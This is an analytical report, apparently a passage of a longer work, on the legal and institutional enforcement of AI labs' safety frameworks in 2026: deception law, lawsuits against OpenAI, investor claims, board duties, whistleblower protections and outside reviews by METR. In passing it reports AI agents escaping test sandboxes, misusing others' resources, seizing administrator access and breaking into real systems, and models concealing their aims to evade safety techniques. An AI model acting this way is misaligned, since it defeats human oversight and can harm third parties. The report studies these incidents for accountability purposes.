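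The FTC's case against Facebook shows how a company can face legal action for misleading the public about a policy it wrote for itself. Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information, but in December 2009 it changed the site so that some details they had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. It also claimed to have checked the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" programme. The FTC alleged in 2011 that those apps had received no extra security checks.

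Facebook settled without paying a fine, but it accepted an FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC accused it of breaking the order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC usually can't obtain a civil penalty for a first deception under section 5, so its main power then is to turn a company's promise into an order that the company can't rewrite.

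A false claim that a model had passed its safety tests would closely resemble the claim about verified apps, though the FTC might have more trouble showing that it was material. Facebook's users cared who could see their friend lists, but someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may never have thought about biological weapons tests. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier would probably care whether a model had passed.

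California's unfair competition law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be fraudulent in this sense if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if nobody relied on it. The Attorney General can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. In *People v. Hyundai*, a complaint against the carmaker, the Attorney General described these penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition.

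Small penalties per violation can add up to large sums. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If an AI company emailed a false claim about its testing to 100,000 Californian customers and a judge counted each email as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, or $2,500 per email. That is more than the $200 million it cost the company in the earlier example to change the rule openly.

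A company's blog post about safety could be treated as advertising under California law. An activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike argued that the statements weren't advertising. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that the state's false advertising law could apply, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

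Kasky had not lost any money, and in 2004 California's voters ended suits like his by limiting private claims under the Unfair Competition Law to those who had lost money or property. That could be an obstacle for four non-profits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026, although a court ruling since the 2004 vote lets organisations count resources they diverted to deal with the practice as a loss. The non-profits ask only for an injunction in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Much of their opening argument relies on executives' own warnings about AI, which is unusual because the law is best known for its use against false reassurances.

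### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit is a more conventional test. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the unfair competition law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances, not SB 53. Although a breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law, California opens by arguing that OpenAI misled and endangered people, not that it failed to follow a framework it had filed under SB 53.

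According to California, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had safeguards throughout development, including sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to stop a model from getting out and doing damage, and robust monitoring of its models. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

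The state relies mainly on the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems in another incident, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

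If California proves that OpenAI broke its internal policies, that would be evidence that the assurances were false, but the state would still need to identify a statement that the breach made untrue and show that the statement was likely to deceive people. OpenAI's exact words will matter, because "we monitor our models" could be true of nearly every test and still give a false impression of the one that went wrong. OpenAI could also argue that ordinary ChatGPT users paid no attention to how it isolated research models. California could respond that it alleges OpenAI misled the public as well as its customers.

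The nuisance claim could succeed even if every statement OpenAI ever made about safety was accurate. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. If a judge decided that careless testing of hacking agents was a nuisance, the court could order OpenAI to change its testing, a remedy called abatement. The state could also use OpenAI's written policies as evidence of which precautions the company considered necessary.

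California wants an injunction, abatement and civil penalties. OpenAI responded publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI's objection to being singled out is fair, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company's assurances were misleading.

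California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state had served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An investigator needs internal records for a case like this because the public assurances don't show what happened in the tests. California's claims are still allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them.

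### The FTC and other states

The FTC is at an earlier stage. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported in October that the agency had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a consumer protection investigation. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Together, these records would help in a deception case because they allow a comparison between what a company advertised and what it did. But the FTC may also be considering an unfairness claim, which requires substantial harm to consumers but not a false statement.

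Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company published its filing to sell shares. The FTC uses demands for documents or testimony to gather evidence, and it has not announced that either company deceived anyone.

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They argued that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including statutes on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including any policies, procedures or protocols meant to make its model evaluations safe and any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards. If OpenAI's staff had warned that a test broke the rules,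 those records would help show what the company knew when it reassured the public.

The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The letter was not legally binding, since only a court could order OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI still had a strong reason to keep the records, because judges can punish a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

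Florida, one of the fifteen states, had already sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety and falsely assured ChatGPT users that the product was safe. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit makes ten claims, names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's deceptive practices law. In September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Florida may find it easier than California to show that the alleged assurances mattered to consumers, because they were about a product those consumers were using.

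### Why codes of conduct rarely mislead investors

Investors can also sue over false statements, but the falsehood must be material to an investment, which in US courts means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of an incident costing $50 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, so even an unlikely disaster can be material.

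General promises of good conduct usually fail this test. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the law, and whose code of ethics stressed accurate, lawful record-keeping. Medicare officials then found serious compliance failures and temporarily stopped the company from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its share price fell. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the shareholders' claims. It considered the code puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and the descriptions of compliance too generic to be a guarantee.

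The appeals court that covers California had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive had resigned after the company found he had broken its standards of business conduct, and shareholders argued that the standards had misled them. The court held that such a code is inherently aspirational. It sets out how staff should behave, and investors can't take it as a statement that everyone complies.

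*Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) left investors slightly more room to sue. Investors said that statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first" had kept the bank's share price too high until regulators accused it of deceiving clients over a mortgage investment. The US Supreme Court left open whether the statements were too vague to mislead anyone, but ruled that judges must consider how generic they were when deciding whether they had affected the share price. That issue determined whether the investors could sue as a group. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that they could not, partly because the statements matched the later bad news so loosely.

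Specific claims about safety are much riskier for a company. The mining company Vale stated in its sustainability reports that inspectors had certified all its dams as stable. In 2019, one of those dams, at Brumadinho in Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, later alleged that Vale had obtained such certificates dishonestly. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023, so no court ruled on the allegations.

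By the same reasoning, "we are committed to safe AI" is almost impossible to prove false, while "we completed the tests our policy requires" is fairly easy to check against the test records. But if the policy requires only "appropriate" testing, a claim of compliance is also hard to disprove, because the policy itself is hard to breach.

When a company says it believes its safeguards are adequate, investors can reasonably assume that it has some basis for that belief. If its own testers had just reported the opposite and the company left that out, its statement of opinion could mislead investors even if the chief executive sincerely believed it.

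### Anthropic's filing to go public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains both vague and specific safety disclosures. The cover refers to the company's "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility, which a court would probably treat as an aspiration. It also explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. This is a real legal duty, but an investor would struggle to prove that the company had struck the wrong balance.

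Anthropic's warnings about risk are more concrete. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic conceding that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". US courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened, and the words "have been" avoid that mistake. Anthropic also states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone build chemical or biological weapons.

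According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". An investor who later lost money because of a misaligned model could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility.

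In these passages, Anthropic mostly protects itself by warning investors that safety could fail. It does not claim in them to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The pages where Anthropic reports how it is meeting its voluntary commitments are a better source of checkable statements. Investors can sometimes sue over statements outside a prospectus, but they must usually prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Buyers who sue over a registration statement generally don't have to prove this. Their claims depend on the text in force when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic had already amended its filing by November.

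The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing, and also understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That willingness could matter to investors whatever they think about the risk of extinction, because it could lead the company to delay a profitable model. A month after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

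Employees' public statements can make this kind of criticism harder to dismiss. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that if Anthropic plays down the risk, Evan Hubinger, one of its alignment science leads, is on record contradicting it. His statements would help an investor prove what the company knew. But Anthropic discloses that people inside the company have raised concerns about existential risk, and investors who have read such warnings in the press already have much of the information they would accuse it of leaving out.

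Investor suits also compensate only investors. If a company lied about its testing and its share price never fell, shareholders would have no loss to recover, even if the untested model had injured thousands of people.

### Directors who ignore warnings

Directors can in rare cases be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are incorporated, the duty of oversight is known as the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. A shareholder brings the claim on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

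The shareholder must show bad faith, not just bad judgement. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar case after two 737 MAX crashes and settled it for $237.5 million.

If a safety framework requires test results to go to the board, directors will find it harder to claim that they had no warning. But ignoring a voluntary policy would not normally breach their duty of oversight, which courts apply mostly to breaches of the law rather than to business risks. SB 53 may have changed that for large developers by requiring them to comply with their published frameworks. Directors who knowingly let managers violate a framework could therefore be letting the company break the law.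 No court is known to have tested this argument, and a plaintiff would have to prove what the directors knew.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI also answers to charity regulators, because it began as a non-profit and a non-profit foundation still controls it. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains that when a non-profit operates in California for charitable purposes, the law treats its assets as held in trust for those purposes, and the Attorney General must ensure that the non-profit uses them that way.

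This gave California and Delaware bargaining power when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had made concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and had committed to stay in California (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published similar terms when she decided not to object. On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

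The Preparedness Framework gives nobody outside OpenAI a veto over amendments, but OpenAI can't simply withdraw these undertakings, because it made them to public officials in return for permission to go ahead. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes the California agreement as binding. The two attorneys general can enforce the terms, and they could also ask a court to act if OpenAI had obtained their consent by describing its safety procedures falsely.

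The undertakings specify who can stop a release and what directors may consider, but they leave the tests and thresholds to OpenAI. The safety committee may stop a dangerous model but doesn't have to. The public can't enforce the terms directly. Advocates can petition an attorney general, as they did over the restructuring, and a donor may be able to sue over a gift, as Elon Musk tried to do. Otherwise, enforcement depends on two elected attorneys general with many other priorities. California sued OpenAI in November, but neither of the laws listed on the complaint's cover was about charities.

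### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

A lawyer who has read the Cigna and Vale cases would advise an AI company to publish more statements like Cigna's and fewer like Vale's. This leads to the objection that deception law punishes the companies that tell the public most, much as SB 53 can favour those that promise little.

The cautious wording in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents is consistent with this objection. But according to GovAI, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because of competition from less careful rivals, which it would have faced even if nobody could sue it. Fear of liability may therefore have affected the wording more than the decision to drop the commitment.

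Candour about danger also carries legal risk. The four non-profits that sued in November quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and use it as a reason to stop the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its safety positions could attract "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic could hardly have left such warnings out, because investors could then have sued it for hiding a material risk.

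A company can choose vague language only when nobody with power over it insists on detail. A bank that wants a guarantee that the company follows a named version of its framework won't accept a statement of values, and a researcher choosing between employers may ask which tests have stopped a launch. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their safety practices. A developer that makes a false claim in response risks liability for deception, and one that says nothing violates the statute.

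Privacy policies suggest how much a publication requirement can achieve. California passed a law in 2003 requiring commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Companies could no longer protect themselves by publishing nothing, and regulators gained written promises to enforce. But many of those policies are long, heavily qualified and of little use to anyone trying to find out what a company does with their data. Safety frameworks could easily become just as uninformative. Legislators could make that less likely by requiring companies to disclose specific facts, such as how many days outside testers had and whether they had access to the final version of the model. A company can't meet that requirement with a statement of its values, and a regulator can check the numbers it gives against the testers' records.

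## Enforcement inside the company and by outside reviewers

Courts and regulators usually examine a safety framework long after the release in dispute. People inside the company can act before the release, and so can outside reviewers if the company gives them access. Their influence depends on what they can see, what they can block, and who can remove or overrule them.

### Officers, committees and boards

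| Who | What they see | What they can block | Who can remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group** | Test results and reports on safeguards | Nothing; it makes recommendations | OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and may decide without them |
| **OpenAI Foundation's safety committee** | What OpenAI reports to it | Any release, even one within the company's risk thresholds | The Foundation's board |
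| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer** | Risk assessments and staff reports of noncompliance | Probably a release, by withholding approval | Anthropic, as the officer's employer |
| **Company boards** | Mostly what managers tell them | Any management decision | The Foundation at OpenAI; the trust and shareholders at Anthropic |
| **Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust** | What Anthropic shares with it | Risk Reports that rely heavily on the danger from rivals | Sitting trustees choose new ones; others can amend the trust's terms |

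The Safety Advisory Group sees the evidence early but has no vote. If the chief executive rejects its advice, its members can take the matter to the board or resign. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can drop a persistent objector without dismissing anyone.

Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together. If both must agree, as the wording suggests, the officer can hold up a release by refusing. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief executive would find a co-founder harder to push aside than an ordinary manager, but a co-founder also has a large financial stake in the company's success.

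Only a board can dismiss the chief executive. But directors work part-time and get most of their information from the people they supervise, so they may not learn of a launch in time to ask whether it complies with company policy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the strongest formal power of any body in the table, and two attorneys general can insist that OpenAI respect it. But when OpenAI restructured in 2025, the Foundation's board had nearly the same members as the company's board. A director who approved a launch on the company's board is unlikely to welcome the Foundation's committee stopping it.

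Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep control away from people who profit from its sales. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, and they elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The trust doesn't approve ordinary releases. To stop one, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones overruled the chief executive, which could take months.

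The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune reported that the trust's terms could still be amended, and that the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The trustees therefore depend partly on the founders' continued support.

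### The 2023 OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They had the legal right to do it, and investors in the for-profit subsidiary, including Microsoft, had no vote.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed it too. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four left the board. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

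The employees had no formal power over any of this, but if they had left, the directors would have been running a company with almost no staff. The employees were probably motivated partly by loyalty to Altman and doubts about the board's poorly explained decision. Money may also have been a motive, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

The dispute did not concern a breach of a specific safety rule, although Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. It still matters for safety frameworks because a board that stopped a popular launch could face the same threat of mass resignation. Staff could also use the threat to defend a policy, by refusing to work on a model that had skipped its tests. They would need similar numbers, however, because a company can replace three people who resign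 in protest much more easily than 700.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

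OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also said, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three researchers broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

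Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

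OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

Later that month, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI looked through the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. The researchers had reportedly set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt to delete automatically. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated the attack alongside METR. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking whether anyone shared a secret, but using them doesn't show that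 anyone did.

Both accounts could be largely true. Suppose a company's written rule forbids staff to share internal information without approval, but its researchers routinely talk to outside experts and their managers encourage it. When outside investigators then need quick, candid answers, a researcher who gives them without waiting for approval is following normal practice but breaking the written rule. The letter describes a similar situation, saying that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation. OpenAI insists that the policies were clear.

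A company has good reasons for a confidentiality rule. Competitors and foreign governments would like to know how its models work, and a technique leaked by a well-meaning safety researcher can still do harm. But if the company suddenly enforces the rule after tolerating looser conduct, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations are still safe. The easiest response is to stop talking to outsiders, even about matters that no rule makes confidential. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clearly state how employees may work with outside safety groups. That would help honest employees whichever account is right.

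The public record doesn't establish what the three shared, with whom, or which rules they broke. The House members asked about all of this and wanted answers by 13 November. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. It would be equally useful to know whether OpenAI had overlooked similar conduct by people who worked on products. Under at-will employment, OpenAI did not have to prove its case to anyone before dismissing the three.

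The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and METR was one of the four organisations in the pilot OpenAI described in November. It is harder to find out whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely to METR.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower protection

An employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can usually report it internally. Anthropic's staff may report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has an anonymous hotline. Anonymity protects people less in small teams. If only four engineers knew that a test had failed, a manager who reads the report can probably guess who wrote it. Anonymity also makes it harder for an investigator to ask follow-up questions.

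Outsiders rarely learn what these reports lead to. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed lapses it had found while reviewing its first year under the policy, including evaluations it finished three days late. The review found non-compliance and led to changes in the rules, but it doesn't show how the company would have handled a complaint from a single employee.

A warning at OpenAI seems to have had little effect. The House members' letter, citing *The New York Times*, says that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin reports that when OpenAI later replayed the attack with its new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had apparently identified an important weakness, but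 the people they warned were also responsible for the schedule.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who act as whistleblowers. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. That probably includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a salesperson who overhears that the tests were faked. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct.

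Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The company can't use a confidentiality policy to prevent such a report. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a report that a developer has breached its framework can qualify. Breaches of a company's more ambitious promises are less certain to qualify when it keeps those promises in a separate voluntary policy.

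If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This removes much of the advantage that an at-will employer usually has. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

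The protection might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, given their work on the attack. But METR is a non-profit, and SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include non-profits or journalists. To rely on the law, the researchers would have to connect their dismissal to something they had told a manager or an official. They might also need to show that they had reported a danger or a violation rather than just discussed research.

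Whistleblowers can also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission when a company has misled investors. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million, and federal law prohibits retaliation against them. As AI companies sell shares to the public, a false statement about safety testing could lead to a securities case, and an engineer with the test records would be a valuable witness.

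### Resignations and public letters

Employees who can't resolve their concerns internally can resign and explain why. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a team at OpenAI working on the control of highly capable AI, left and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board announced a safety and security committee. Other people had also left and the press was covering OpenAI's exit agreements, so the committee can't be attributed to Leike's resignation alone.

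Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) places his resignation days before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. The Hugging Face attack had already put both companies under pressure. When a researcher resigns in protest, the company loses an employee and gets brief bad press, but it also no longer has that critic in its meetings.

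Public letters let staff object without leaving. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public about risks when internal channels had failed. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers. Each signer takes less risk when so many others sign, because a company would struggle to dismiss them all. But that letter asked for a change across the industry. Objecting to a particular launch is harder, because the facts are often confidential and few people know them.

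In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

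Six days later, news broke that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models. Staff opinion may have contributed to that decision, though the tests that worried the staff would have worried managers as well. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Most of these policies also require checks at release, so keeping a model internal would remove the event that triggers them.

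### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the company's August report. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

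The reviewers saw the internal version of the report, including material Anthropic had removed from the public version. Some of the removed examples suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is a strong reason to give outside reviewers access to internal material.

But Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from that report and could not independently test whether Anthropic had described its systems accurately. In March, METR had received an unredacted report on sabotage risk and other materials, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

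METR got much wider access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself thought could be interpreted in several ways.

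METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold, so METR's doubt had no automatic effect. An outside reviewer is most useful in disagreements like this, because the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

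Reviewers can also change what a company does before they write anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

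### The audits agreed with the White House

The US government has also asked for outside review. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

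These dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The commitments are voluntary. No statute requires the audits, and a company would not be fined for missing the deadline. The government could still put pressure on the company in other ways, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. If a company falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls, regulators could treat the announcement as deceptive.

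Oddly, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who starts without a standard can check whether a company follows its own policy, but has little basis for calling the policy too weak. The companies will also choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so an auditor who is too critical may lose a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which is one reason the law regulates them.

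The value of the audits will depend on details such as whether auditors can see internal models and publish without the company's permission, and what happens when they find a breach. An auditor who reports only to the chief executive gives the company useful advice, but requiring reports to the board as well makes it harder for directors to say later that nobody warned them.

### Whether review without a veto is enforcement

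Some people would count outside review as enforcement even when the reviewer can't stop a release. A company can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill when a reviewer finds and publishes a breach, and managers who expect this may follow the policy to avoid it.

The argument works only if the reviewer can publish. In the earlier invented example, changing a rule openly cost the company $200 million, while a secret breach cost $900 million if exposed, which had a one in ten chance of happening. Suppose the company now brings in a reviewer who would notice half of all secret breaches, but vetoes publication four times out of five. The review then exposes one breach in ten. Combined with the original risk, the chance of exposure is about 19%, so a secret breach costs $171 million on average, still less than changing the rule openly. Without the veto, the chance would be 55% and the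 average cost $495 million.

A veto is less useful to the company if the reviewer may announce that it was used, as METR could with Anthropic's redactions in November, because readers would suspect the worst. But a company that dislikes the terms can also decline to invite the reviewer back. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argued that the public currently learns only what the labs choose to reveal about safety incidents. The METR reviews are a partial exception, since they contain criticism that Anthropic would not have written about itself, though Anthropic still set the terms on which METR saw the evidence.

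Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter test. They argue that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and who answer for failing to do so. At most laboratories, they say, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. They also want evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, because an untested power is only a claim. Many of the companies' internal bodies would struggle to meet this standard too.

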